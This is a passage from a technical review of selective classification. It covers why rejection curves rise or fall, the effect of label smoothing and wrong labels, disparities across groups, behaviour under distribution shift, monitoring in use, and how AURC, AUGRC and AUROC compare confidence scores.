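| Entropy | 0.597 | 0.197 |
| Highest normalised logit | 0.169 | 0.202 |

Replacing maximum probability with the logit margin more than halves the area for EfficientNet-V2-XL but slightly worsens it for VGG16. New scores gave clear improvements for 58 of the 84 networks, while maximum probability was already about as good as any alternative for the other 26. An evaluator should therefore compare the scores on held-out cases and keep maximum probability if no other score does better.

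In these results, temperature scaling can move the curve a long way, which qualifies the earlier finding that it rarely does. The temperature that gives the best ranking differs from the one that gives the best calibration. A low temperature makes maximum probability order the cases much as the logit margin does, which is why the areas under the two scores' curves are nearly equal for EfficientNet-V2-XL.

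Cattelan and Silva concluded that the poor curves may be due to *underconfidence*, particularly when a network gives too much probability to classes that are not serious candidates. Networks with very high probabilities tended to rank their answers well, while those with more moderate probabilities gained most from a new confidence score. These results are evidence against overconfidence, which had seemed a natural explanation.

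Suppose a network gives one image a top probability of 0.55 and spreads the other 0.45 evenly over 999 classes. It gives a second image probabilities of 0.70 and 0.29 for the top two classes. Maximum probability ranks the second image higher, although only that image has a strong runner-up class. The logit margin ranks the first image higher, at 7.1 versus 0.9, because it ignores the probability in the remaining classes.

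### Label smoothing

Cattelan and Silva suspected that training with softened labels caused this underconfidence. The most common method is *label smoothing*. A network normally learns to give the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. With $K$ classes and smoothing strength $\alpha$, the targets become

$$1 - \alpha + \frac{\alpha}{K} \ \text{ for the correct class}, \qquad \frac{\alpha}{K} \ \text{ for each other class}.$$

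For ten digits and $\alpha = 0.1$, the targets are 0.91 for the correct digit and 0.01 for each of the others. Label smoothing often improves accuracy because it discourages the network from fitting the training labels too closely.

In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of label smoothing on rejection. They trained two kinds of network on ImageNet and a third to label every pixel in street scenes, changing only the smoothing strength $\alpha$ between training runs. Smoothing sometimes lowered the error rate when there were few or no rejections, but at lower coverage the smoothed networks did worse, and more so with stronger smoothing. To keep errors on accepted ImageNet images to 1%, every smoothed network had to reject almost everything. In one street scene, the networks trained with and without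 smoothing both mistook part of a pavement for road, but only the one trained without it was uncertain about the mistake.

It isn't obvious why smoothing should affect the ranking. A network that learned the smoothed probabilities perfectly would keep its answers in the right order, because smoothing changes every probability by the same increasing formula. Xia and colleagues argue that the damage arises because a network fits some images better than others. At each training step, smoothing adds a downward push on the highest logit equal to

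$$\alpha\,(1 - P_{\text{error}}) - \frac{\alpha}{K},$$

where $P_{\text{error}}$ is the true probability that the prediction is wrong. Suppose two ImageNet predictions have the same confidence, but one is 95% likely to be right and the other 60%. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the push is about 0.095 on the first and 0.060 on the second. Smoothing therefore lowers the more reliable prediction's highest logit further, which tends to lower its confidence relative to the other's.

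To test this, Xia and colleagues added 50,889 sketches, which the networks fitted less well, to 40,000 ImageNet photographs. They then accepted the most confident 10% of the combined set, or 9,088 images:

| Training | Errors on photographs | Errors on sketches | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 94 | 74 | 1.8% |
| $\alpha = 0.1$ | 174 | 296 | 5.2% |
| $\alpha = 0.2$ | 225 | 549 | 8.5% |
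| $\alpha = 0.3$ | 258 | 647 | 10.0% |

About three-quarters of the additional errors were on sketches, as the explanation predicts.

Cattelan and Silva's normalised score largely fixed the smoothed networks' curves but improved the ordinary networks' curves little. Xia and colleagues found that, among smoothed predictions with the same maximum probability, wrong ones tended to have higher top logits than right ones. They argue that normalisation uses this information, which the softmax discards.

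Their proof doesn't quite cover the score they tested. It compares sets of logits that differ only by a constant, but the score first subtracts the mean, which removes that constant. After that subtraction, a higher top logit at the same maximum probability means the remaining probability is concentrated on fewer classes, which makes them serious alternatives to the predicted class. This version of the explanation therefore agrees with Cattelan and Silva's.

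Xia and colleagues note that many networks whose confidence scores ranked predictions poorly in earlier comparisons had been trained with label smoothing. It is so common on ImageNet that papers often don't mention it, so someone who downloads a trained network may not know it was used. Good calibration doesn't rule out label smoothing, which can improve calibration while making the ranking worse.

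### Wrong labels among the most confident errors

When a test label is wrong, a correct answer counts as an error. If 1% of the labels are wrong at every level of confidence, even a perfect classifier's curve will stay flat at 99%.

A single wrong label among the most confident cases has a more visible effect. Suppose the only apparent error in the top 100 cases is the 20th most confident. As the evaluator rejects cases, accuracy falls from 99% with 100 cases left to 95% with 20 left, then jumps to 100% when the next rejection removes the error.

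Traub and colleagues found this pattern in 2024 on CIFAR-10. One classifier made 446 errors, and four of them caused the first four peaks in its selective-risk curve, all within the most confident 27% of the images. The images it misclassified most confidently were highly ambiguous or mislabeled.

Recent audits suggest that wrong labels are common where accurate classifiers disagree with the label. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined benchmarks made from images that earlier networks had misclassified. On ImageNet-Hard, 42% to 48% of the errors of the five most accurate models were on images flagged as mislabelled. The share is probably lower on ordinary test sets, because selecting images that earlier networks got wrong also selects for wrong labels. Wrong labels are likely to be overrepresented among a classifier's most confident errors too, since picking out those errors is a similar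 kind of selection.

Software can miss many of these labels. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports a review of 40,000 test pages from a collection of scanned documents. The review found wrong or uncertain labels on 11.8% of the pages. *Confident learning*, an automatic method for finding labels that conflict with a classifier's predictions, estimated only 2% to 6%, depending on the classifier. With its default settings, it found fewer than a quarter of the labels the review had identified.

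Reviewers should therefore label the most confident errors themselves, without seeing the test label or the classifier's answer. If several reviewers agree on a class other than the test label, the label is probably wrong. If they disagree, the case is ambiguous, and the classifier may be overconfident. They should also review some equally confident cases that were scored as correct, since a wrong label can match a wrong answer. Correcting only the apparent errors can raise the measured accuracy but never lower it.

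### From shape to likely cause

Several of these causes can occur together. Trying another score is often the easiest check, because it needs no new labels or retraining. If a floor on the error rate disappears with the new score, the old score caused it. If the floor remains with every score, wrong labels or ambiguous cases become more likely causes. Plotting separate curves for different kinds of cases can also help, because the overall curve may rise while the curve for one group falls.

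| Shape of the curve | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Small dip near the right end | Too few cases left | Compare the window with the cases above it, then repeat on new cases |
| Flat at 100% | No errors left to reject | None, unless few cases remain; a lower threshold may give the same accuracy |
| Flat, with an early end | Many cases tied at the highest scores, or threshold steps that are too large | Count the distinct scores, and use smaller steps |
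| Levels off well below 100%, or falls on a large test | Score unsuited to the classifier | Try the logit margin and normalised logits on held-out cases |
| Good accuracy with no rejection, but almost no coverage at a strict error limit | Label smoothing | Check how the network was trained, then normalise its logits or retrain without smoothing |
| Falls for a long code but not for a shorter one | Possibly correlated bit errors | Count simultaneous bit errors, and train the bits separately |
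| Declines, then jumps at high rejection rates | A few very confident errors, possibly with wrong labels | Have several people relabel those cases without seeing the original labels |
| Stays below 100% with every score | Wrong labels or ambiguous cases | Relabel a sample of confident cases, both right and wrong |

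## Curves for separate groups and for changed data

A rejection curve depends on the classifier, the confidence score and the population of cases. The same classifier and score can produce a rising curve on all of an office's mail, a falling curve on part of it, and a different curve on next year's mail.

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 envelopes come from people who write digits in a continental European style, in which a 1 has a long upstroke and looks much like an American 7. A machine that learned mostly from American handwriting reads many of these 1s as 7s, and the neater the writing, the higher its confidence score. At the threshold of 0.70, the totals are the same as before, but the two groups differ greatly:

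| | American style | Continental style | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelopes | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy with no rejection | 96.8% | 40% | 94% |
| Envelopes rejected | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| Right among accepted | 778 of 780 | 6 of 20 | 784 of 800 |
| Selective accuracy | 99.7% | 30% | 98% |

Rejection raises overall accuracy by 4 percentage points but lowers accuracy on continental envelopes by 10. Of the 16 misreadings that the machine accepts, 14 are on continental envelopes. The machine also rejects 60% of continental envelopes, compared with 18% of the other group, so continental mail waits for a human reader more often.

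The overall selective accuracy at a threshold $t$ is a weighted average of the group accuracies $A_g$:

$$A(t) = \sum_g w_g(t)\,A_g(t),$$

where $w_g$ is group $g$'s share of the accepted cases. Raising the threshold changes the weights as well as the accuracies. Here the continental share falls from 5% to 2.5%, which helps the overall figure.

The weights can make the overall curve rise while every group's curve falls. Suppose a machine reads 490 of 500 typed envelopes and 300 of 500 handwritten ones correctly. It then accepts 450 typed envelopes, 440 of them read correctly, and 100 handwritten ones, 55 of them read correctly. Accuracy falls from 98% to 97.8% on typed mail and from 60% to 55% on handwritten mail, but rises from 79% to 90% overall. This happens because the score mainly separates typed envelopes from handwritten ones and doesn't favor correct readings within either type.

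### Five data sets with a misleading cue

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) drew group curves for five data sets where earlier classifiers had relied on a misleading cue. In one set of celebrity photographs, for example, blond hair is associated with being female, so a network meant to detect blond hair may partly detect gender instead. Each combination of correct label and cue, such as blond men, formed one group. Most of the data sets had four groups, and MultiNLI, which has three labels, had six. The networks never received the group as an input.

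| Data set | Task | Misleading cue | Group with the lowest accuracy | That group's curve as coverage falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Is the person blond? | Gender | Blond men | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird? | Background | Waterbirds on land | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Is there fluid around the lung? | Chest tube or other support device | Patients with fluid but no device | Mixed |
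| CivilComments | Is the comment toxic? | Mention of Christianity | Toxic comments that mention it | Mixed |
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it or neither? | Words such as "never" | "Neither" pairs with such words | Rises slowly |

In the first four data sets, the group with the lowest accuracy was also the smallest, with 0.9% to 4.9% of the training examples. Average accuracy improved on all five data sets as coverage fell, so an evaluator who looked only at the overall curves would have found nothing wrong.

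On CelebA, the more confident the network was about a blond man, the more likely it was to be wrong. A calibrated score can't give a falling curve, so the scores were not calibrated for blond men, even if they matched the accuracy on all photographs. This matters for the X-ray data. Doctors commonly treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so patients who have fluid but no device may be the ones nobody has diagnosed or treated yet.

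Even when every group's curve rises, the differences between groups can widen. On MultiNLI, halving the overall coverage raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. Rejection cut the error rate by less than a third in the worst group and by more than three-quarters in the next-worst.

These results used the maximum softmax probability as the confidence score. Jones and colleagues also tried a score that came from running the network ten times with random internal units switched off. Confidence was highest where the outputs varied least. This score gave a similar pattern but did slightly worse.

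The paper measured how unevenly rejection helped by comparing the real score with a "group-agnostic reference", which accepts the same numbers of right and wrong answers but picks them at random, without regard to group. In the postal example, the real score keeps 784 of 940 right answers and 16 of 60 wrong ones. Keeping the same fractions of the continental envelopes would leave about 17 right answers and 8 wrong ones, for 68% accuracy instead of 30%. On the worst groups, the real scores did substantially worse than this reference. Nobody could use the reference in practice, because it requires knowing which answers are right.

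### Signed confidence and the 50% line

Jones and colleagues explain the curves through *signed confidence*, which is the confidence score counted as positive if the prediction was right and negative if it was wrong. (They call it the margin, but it is not the top-two margin.) A threshold $t$ rejects every case between $-t$ and $t$. The accepted right answers lie above $t$ and the accepted wrong ones below $-t$. If $F(x)$ is the share of cases with signed confidence below $x$, then

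$$A(t) = \frac{1-F(t)}{1-F(t)+F(-t)}.$$

Raising the threshold increases selective accuracy if it removes a larger fraction of the accepted wrong answers than of the accepted right ones. This restates the earlier slope rule.

Their main theorem covers distributions of signed confidence that are symmetric about their centre and meet one condition on shape. For such distributions, the curve rises at every threshold if accuracy without rejection is at least 50%, and falls at every threshold if it is lower.

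The shape condition, called *left-log-concavity*, concerns how quickly the left tail thins out. If the tail is cut away in equal steps leftward from the centre, each step must remove at least as large a fraction of what remains as the step before. A bell curve meets the condition, and so does an equal mixture of two bell curves of the same width. Distributions with very heavy tails do not meet it, because far from the centre each step removes a smaller fraction than the last, so some extremely confident errors remain at almost any threshold.

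The 50% line follows from the symmetry. If accuracy is above 50%, the centre of the distribution is above zero, so $-t$ is further from the centre than $t$ is. The cut-off for wrong answers is therefore further out in the tail, so raising $t$ slightly removes a larger fraction of the wrong answers than of the right ones. The reverse is true if the centre is below zero.

Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped signed confidence with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 1.5 and at −0.5:

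| Threshold | Accuracy, centre 1.5 | Accuracy, centre −0.5 | Accuracy, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.3% | 30.9% | 62.1% |
| 1 | 99.1% | 17.8% | 70.7% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 8.5% | 82.4% |

The combined distribution is symmetric about 0.5 and meets the shape condition, so the theorem predicts both the rising overall curve and the falling curve of the second group. The theorem is also consistent with the results on CelebA, where the worst group's accuracy was below 50% before any rejection.

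Symmetry is a strong requirement, and without it, accuracy alone doesn't determine the direction of the curve. If the machine assigns random scores to its 940 right and 60 wrong readings, the curve is flat at 94%, even though accuracy is far above 50%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because 94% of the signed confidences are positive and the other 6% form a smaller mirror image on the negative side, so the distribution as a whole isn't symmetric.

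Jones and colleagues extended the theorem to some lopsided distributions. Stretching a symmetric distribution towards confident right answers keeps a rising curve rising, and stretching it towards confident errors keeps a falling curve falling. The worst groups on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device fit neither case. Their accuracy was above 50%, but their distributions stretched towards confident errors, and their curves first rose and then fell. Jones and colleagues left open what conditions produce such curves. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a group is safe from a falling curve because the classifier gets more than half of it right.

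They also worked out when rejection favours the worst group, given that every group's accuracy is above 50%. Near a threshold of zero, the worst group must have enough unsure cases to make up for its extra errors. If the classifier errs on 25% of the worst group and 5% of the others, the share of unsure cases must be at least five times as high in the worst group. If the two groups' distributions have the same log-concave shape (a bell curve, for example) and differ only in their centres, the worst group never does better than it would under the group-agnostic reference. This is roughly the situation on CheXpert-device.

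### Training for the worst group

Rejection tends to widen large differences in accuracy between groups, so Jones and colleagues tried to reduce these differences during training. They used *group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO), which minimises the highest group loss instead of the average loss. This made accuracies much more similar across groups. The worst group's accuracy rose at about the rate of the group-agnostic reference as coverage fell, though small shortfalls remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device.

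The few exceptions included two MultiNLI groups, whose accuracy dropped at about 20% overall coverage. At that coverage, the network accepted less than 1% of the cases in those groups. Jones and colleagues read the 20 most confident examples from the two groups and found that 17 had wrong labels.

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, which many data sets lack. The trained network doesn't need group labels to make predictions, but drawing the group curves requires them for the test cases. Small groups also give imprecise curves. With 6 right answers on 20 accepted continental envelopes, the 95% Wilson interval for accuracy is 15% to 52%, so the fall from 40% to 30% could be chance. The office would have to collect many more such envelopes to find out.

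### A moved curve and a failed threshold

When the data change after an evaluator has drawn the curve, the curve can move, so that the same rejection rate no longer gives the same accuracy. The error rate at a fixed threshold can also change. Either change can happen without the other.

Suppose a new scanner raises every confidence score slightly without changing the machine's answers or the ranking of the envelopes by confidence. The curve stays the same, but the old threshold of 0.70 now rejects 100 envelopes instead of 200. If those 100 include 30 of the 60 misreadings, the other 30 are among the 900 accepted envelopes, and the error rate for accepted envelopes rises from 2% to 3.3%. The office can fix this without new labels by raising the threshold until the machine again rejects 20% of envelopes.

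In another office, 80% of the mail is easy, with scores of 0.99 and 99% accuracy, and 20% is hard, with scores of 0.60 and 60% accuracy. In December, half the mail is hard. Accuracy with no rejection drops from 91.2% to 79.5%, so the curve changes. The threshold of 0.70 still gives 99% accuracy, because the scores are calibrated for both kinds of mail, but coverage falls from 80% to 50%, so human readers have to read 50% of the mail instead of 20%.

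A change in the mix of cases can cause both problems. If continental envelopes grow from 5% to 20% of the mail, and nothing changes within each group, the error rate at the old threshold rises from 2% to 7.8%.

Limits that apply within each group would still hold after such a change. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) proves a result of this kind for two classes. If a classifier that can decline cases meets a separate error limit for each class, it still meets both limits when the class proportions change, provided the distribution of cases within each class stays the same.

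### Corrupted images and a new hospital

Rabanser and Papernot tested how rejection curves respond to changed inputs. They sheared, rotated and shifted the data in an artificial two-class problem, and added increasingly severe corruptions to CIFAR-10 images. They also tested a cancer detector on tissue images from a different hospital system. The curve fell further below the oracle curve as the changes grew stronger. They concluded that rejection no longer isolated the easy cases and that the classifiers had begun making wrong predictions with high confidence.

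The gap widens partly because a less accurate classifier leaves more room for ranking mistakes. A random ranking's curve is on average 4.9 percentage points below the oracle curve when the classifier's accuracy is 95%, and 21.6 points below when it is 75%. So a wider gap isn't enough to show that the ranking has become worse.

Cattelan and Silva studied the same question with their normalised area, which corrects for this. They tested the ImageNet networks on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that other researchers collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. The normalised areas were clearly worse on the new photographs, but the networks largely kept their order, with a correlation of 0.983 between old and new areas. Less accurate networks already had worse areas on the original images, and the change in data seemed to damage the confidence ranking only about as much as expected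 from the drop in accuracy.

They also calculated how much coverage a ResNet-50 network would have to lose to keep its original accuracy of 80.8%. The corrupted images come from a standard set with 15 kinds of damage at five levels of severity, and the figures are averages over the 15 kinds. The oracle column is the new accuracy divided by 80.8%.

| Images | Accuracy with no rejection | Coverage at 80.8% accuracy: maximum probability | Normalised logit | Oracle |
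|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet | 80.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Corruption level 1 | 67.8% | 72.1% | 75.2% | 83.9% |
| Corruption level 2 | 58.9% | 52.3% | 58.6% | 72.9% |
| Corruption level 3 | 49.8% | 37.4% | 43.7% | 61.6% |
| Corruption level 4 | 37.9% | 19.3% | 27.0% | 46.9% |
| Corruption level 5 | 26.5% | 8.5% | 14.5% | 32.8% |
| ImageNetV2 | 69.8% | 76.2% | 78.7% | 86.3% |

The table shows both kinds of failure. On the original images, the threshold that gives 80.8% accuracy accepts all of them. Keeping that threshold for corrupted images gives the accuracies in the second column, which fall to 26.5% at the highest level of corruption. The coverage columns show what a new threshold could recover, but finding that threshold requires labelled images with the same corruption.

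The normalised logit kept more coverage than maximum probability at every level, although Cattelan and Silva had tuned it only on clean images. But at level 5 it accepted less than half as many images as the oracle would.

### Confidence and feature distance in ShiftGuard

Scores computed from a classifier's outputs mostly detect ambiguity, but changed data often contain novel inputs. A score that measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images might therefore detect these inputs better. Gogulapati named the ShiftGuard study after this aim, but tested only one trained network, on clean CIFAR-10 images.

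On those images, distance contained some information about errors. Misclassified images were on average 0.71 units from the typical features of their predicted class, compared with 0.56 for correctly classified ones. But the scores that used distance ranked errors worse than confidence alone did, as described earlier.

The weaker ranking also made it harder to certify a threshold. Gogulapati accepted a threshold only if an upper confidence limit on its error rate, computed from labelled calibration images, was at most 5%. The limits allowed for 315 combinations of score, threshold and number of calibration images. The table shows the coverage that each score then achieved on the 10,000 test images:

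| Score | 250 calibration images | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| Maximum probability | 70.8% | 80.4% | 84.8% |
| Both, combined with distance | no threshold certified | 67.7% | 80.6% |
| Distance alone | no threshold certified | no threshold certified | 62.0% |

With entropy and 1,000 calibration images, the error rate on accepted test images was 2.05%, well below the limit, because allowing for 315 combinations makes the method conservative.

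The study is good evidence against adding this simple distance to confidence on familiar data. It provides little evidence about changed data, because clean CIFAR-10 images contain few novel inputs, and the most common errors were confusions between cats and dogs, which seem to come from ambiguity. Gogulapati also did not test stronger distance measures.

The certified limits hold only if future images come from the same population as the calibration images, and Gogulapati warns that they don't extend to shifted data. This condition is easy to break by accident. The people who collected ImageNetV2 tried to reproduce ImageNet's original collection procedure, but ResNet-50 still lost 11 percentage points of accuracy on the new images.

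No method can give a useful guarantee against every possible change in the data. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), in a review of earlier theory, explains that a guarantee must either assume something about the change or let the system decline some inputs. One approach uses labelled old data and unlabelled new data to find a classifier that makes few errors on the new data and rejects little of the old. The classifier may reject much of the new data if they are very different from the old. People can also deliberately alter inputs to make a classifier give wrong answers with high confidence, and a curve from ordinary test cases doesn't show how the classifier will perform on these altered inputs.

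### What to monitor in use

The rejection rate is the easiest to monitor because it needs no labels. In the examples above, it fell from 20% to 10% after the scanner changed and rose from 20% to 50% in December. The full distribution of scores can reveal smaller changes. Rabanser also recommends statistical tests that compare the features of new inputs with those of the training data.

All these checks can miss a change in the labels. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an example in which the inputs stay the same but some of the correct labels change at random. The classifier then produces the same scores and rejects the same share of cases while its accuracy falls. Something similar could happen if a hospital adopted a new definition of a disease. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution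 Shift* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for systems that set a separate threshold for each class. Unlabelled inputs can reveal a change in the features, but without further assumptions, checking whether the thresholds still work requires labelled new cases.

The labelled cases must include accepted ones. The human readers see only the envelopes that the machine rejects, so nobody notices errors among the accepted envelopes unless the office checks some of them too. Suppose it checks 200 accepted envelopes at random and raises an alarm if nine or more are wrong. This rule gives a false alarm about 2% of the time if the true error rate is still 2%, and detects a rise to 7.8% about 98% of the time.

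A random sample can still contain too few items from a small group. Only about five of those 200 envelopes would be continental under the original mixture, so the office should sample each group it cares about separately. It can also count how common each group has become and re-weight the old test results to match. In the example, re-weighting predicts the 7.8% error rate before anyone labels a new envelope, but only if the accuracy and the scores within each group haven't changed.

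After an alarm, the office can redraw the curve using the accepted envelopes it has checked and the rejected ones that people have already read. If it has checked 200 of 800 accepted envelopes and all 200 rejected ones, each accepted envelope in the sample should count four times. If the new curve matches the old one, a new threshold is enough. If the new curve is lower at the rejection rate the office uses, no threshold on the same score will restore both the old accuracy and coverage. The office then has to reject more mail, try another score or retrain the machine.

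## Comparing classifiers by the area under the curve

Large numbers of curves are hard to compare. Traub and colleagues tested 13 confidence scores on six data sets, which gave them 78 curves to rank. Tuning a score automatically also requires a single number to minimise. The usual solution is to average the curve over all coverages, which gives the area under it.

Because the area is an average, it doesn't show where the curve is high or low, which matters most when two curves cross. In the ten-case example, the errors are in fifth, eighth and tenth place, counting from the most confident case. Suppose a second score keeps the same ten answers but puts the errors in fourth, ninth and tenth place. At 80% coverage, the second score has an error rate of 12.5% instead of 25%, so it is better for someone who can check two of the ten answers. At 40% coverage, the first has no errors while the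 second has an error rate of 25%, so the first is better for someone who can check six. The two curves are equal at every other coverage level. Cattelan and Silva point out that the area can't capture how the better choice depends on coverage.

### Areas based on selective risk

Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, proposed measuring confidence scores by the *area under the risk-coverage curve* (AURC), because the field had no agreed measure. If $R_k$ is the selective risk when the system accepts the $k$ most confident of $n$ cases, then

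$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} R_k.$$

The risks for the ten cases are 0 four times, then 1/5, 1/6, 1/7, 1/4, 2/9 and 3/10, and their average is 0.128. Random scores would give 0.3 on average, which is the error rate with no rejection.

AURC mixes the quality of the ranking with the accuracy of the classifier. A value of 0.05 could come from a classifier with 5% errors and random scores, or from one with about 30% errors and a perfect ranking. Geifman and colleagues therefore subtracted the area under the oracle curve to get the *excess AURC*:

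$$\text{E-AURC} = \text{AURC} - \text{AURC}^{*}, \qquad \text{AURC}^{*} \approx r + (1-r)\ln(1-r),$$

where $r$ is the error rate with no rejection. The approximation is for large test sets. On ten cases it gives 0.050, while the exact oracle area is 0.065, so the excess is 0.063. The average gaps that Rabanser and Papernot reported for CIFAR-100 are the same quantity.

The excess still depends on accuracy. The normalised area that Cattelan and Silva used for their ImageNet networks removes much of this dependence by dividing by the excess of a random ranking:

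$$\text{NAURC} = \frac{\text{AURC} - \text{AURC}^{*}}{r - \text{AURC}^{*}}.$$

The ten cases have a *normalised AURC* (NAURC) of 0.27, so their ranking covers 73% of the distance from random to perfect.

When several scores rank the same answers, $r$ and the oracle area are fixed, so all three measures put the scores in the same order. The orders can differ only when the classifiers give different answers. In that case, plain AURC may reveal little about the quality of the confidence scores. After Cattelan and Silva improved the scores of their 84 ImageNet networks, ranking the networks by AURC gave almost exactly the same order as ranking them by accuracy. For this reason, *READY or Not* (2026), which evaluates software agents that can hand tasks to people, reports a pure ranking measure alongside AURC.

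### Areas based on pairs of cases

That ranking measure is *AUROC*, the chance that a random correct prediction outranks a random wrong one. It is named for the area under the ROC curve, which equals this probability, and it doesn't depend on the classifier's accuracy. The ten cases contain 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction. The error in fifth place outranks three correct answers, the one in eighth place outranks one, and the one in tenth place outranks none. The other 17 pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 17/21, or 0.81.

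Traub and colleagues proposed a measure that includes accuracy in a different way. It is the *area under the generalized risk-coverage curve* (AUGRC), which averages the generalized risk over all coverages:

$$\text{AUGRC} = \int_0^1 P(\text{wrong and accepted at coverage } c)\,dc.$$

Joining the points of the ten-case curve with straight lines gives an area of 0.085, while adding up steps gives 0.100. This difference disappears on large test sets.

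To see what the number means, pick one case at random and use its score as the threshold, then pick another case at random. AUGRC is the chance that the second case is wrong and the system accepts it. This can happen in two ways. The first case may be right and the second a wrong one that outranks it, or both may be wrong, in which case the second outranks the first half the time. Adding the two probabilities gives an identity that Traub and colleagues also derive:

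$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\cdot\text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2,$$

where acc is the accuracy with no rejection. For the ten cases, this is 4/21 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3²/2 = 0.04 + 0.045 = 0.085, as before. (Traub and colleagues describe AUGRC as the chance that two random cases are both wrong, or that one is wrong and outranks a right one. That chance is actually twice as large, 0.17 here.)

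If confidence scores are compared on the same answers, accuracy is constant, so the identity implies that AUGRC and AUROC rank the scores in the same order. The two crossing curves, for example, have the same AUROC and the same AUGRC, but their AURCs are 0.128 and 0.141.

### How much one confident error counts

AURC differs from the pair-based measures in the weight it gives each error. An error adds to the selective risk at every coverage at which the system accepts it, and it adds most when few other cases have been accepted. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, calculated the resulting weight. If a share $G$ of all cases has no more confidence than the error does, the system accepts the error at coverages from $1-G$ to 1, and its weight is

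$$\int_{1-G}^{1}\frac{dc}{c} = -\ln(1-G).$$

In AUGRC, the weight is simply proportional to $G$. The table scales both so that the average over all cases is 1.

| Position of the error | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident of 10,000 cases | 9.8 | 2.0 |
| 1% from the top | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| 10% from the top | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Middle | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 90% from the top | 0.1 | 0.2 |

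Suppose a classifier misclassifies 446 of 10,000 images, and its confidence score ranks those 446 last. The AURC is then about 0.0010, and one more error, on the most confident image, would nearly double it. The AUGRC would also be about 0.0010, but the extra error would add only a tenth of that.

Traub and colleagues argue that AURC gives high-confidence errors too much weight, which can reverse a comparison. Suppose two scores each rank the same ten cases from most to least confident, and three of the cases are errors. The first score puts the errors in third, ninth and tenth place, and the second puts them in sixth, seventh and eighth. The first misorders five pairs and the second six, so the first has the better AUROC (0.76 against 0.71) and AUGRC (0.095 against 0.105). But its AURC is worse (0.174 against 0.146) because of the error in third place.

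They found a real case on CIFAR-10 when comparing a score from DeepGamblers, a training method that teaches a network when to decline, with the entropy of predictions averaged over runs with random internal units switched off. DeepGamblers had higher accuracy and a better AUROC but a worse AURC, because of a handful of very confident errors on the ambiguous or mislabelled images described earlier. Among all 13 scores on CIFAR-10, DeepGamblers' score ranked eighth by AURC and third by AUGRC, while the entropy score ranked fifth by AURC and seventh by AUGRC.

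Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three in the ranking of confidence scores on five of the benchmark's six data sets. The rankings were stable when Traub and colleagues redrew the test cases 500 times, so chance in the choice of test cases probably doesn't explain the changes. But ranks can exaggerate small differences. On one of the image sets, five scores had AUGRCs between 0.00686 and 0.00689. The benchmark also doesn't show which measure's ranking is better.

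### The case for AURC

One objection to AURC is partly a matter of definition. Traub and colleagues require that a measure improve whenever accuracy or ranking quality improves and the other stays the same, and they measure ranking quality by AUROC. Any measure that meets this requirement must order scores for a given classifier as AUROC does. AURC can order them differently, so the requirement excludes it. The substantive disagreement is whether an error near the top of the ranking is worse than several errors in the middle.

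In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025, revised 2026) argue that a very confident error stays among the accepted cases however strict the threshold becomes, so no analyst ever reviews it. Two confidence scores can have the same AUROC even if one has many more such errors. Herzog and colleagues therefore chose E-AURC as their main measure for Android malware detectors. They consider it alongside detection performance because E-AURC still depends on the error rate. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, use the same argument to justify training language models to lower their AURC.

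This reasoning is convincing if the system will operate at low coverage, where a few confident errors can make a strict error limit impossible to meet. It is weaker if the system will accept 95% of cases, or if the confident errors are actually labeling mistakes. The choice between E-AURC and AUGRC may also matter less than the dispute suggests. In Herzog and colleagues' comparison of 16 confidence scores, the two metrics' rankings had a rank correlation of 0.91, although the top scores could still be ordered differently.

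### Estimating AURC from a finite sample

Heavy weights on a few cases also make AURC harder to estimate. The usual formula gives the case with the $r$-th lowest confidence out of $n$ the weight

$$\hat\alpha = H_n - H_{n-r}, \qquad H_n = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n}.$$

Zhou and colleagues studied this weight and an alternative, $-\ln\big(1-\tfrac{r}{n+1}\big)$, which gives 0.120 instead of 0.128 on the ten cases. Both are biased in small samples. On average, they are too high for unconfident cases and too low for very confident ones. The typical squared error of $\hat\alpha$ is about

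$$\frac{G}{n(1-G)+1}.$$

For the middle case of 1,000 ranked by confidence, this is 0.001. For the most confident case, it is about 1, regardless of sample size. The errors that count most in AURC therefore have the least certain weights.

The estimate still converges, because each case's share of the total shrinks as the sample grows. Zhou and colleagues proved that its error shrinks at least as fast as $\sqrt{\ln(n)/n}$. Increasing the sample from 100 to 10,000 cases reduces this bound about sevenfold, compared with a tenfold reduction in error for an ordinary average.

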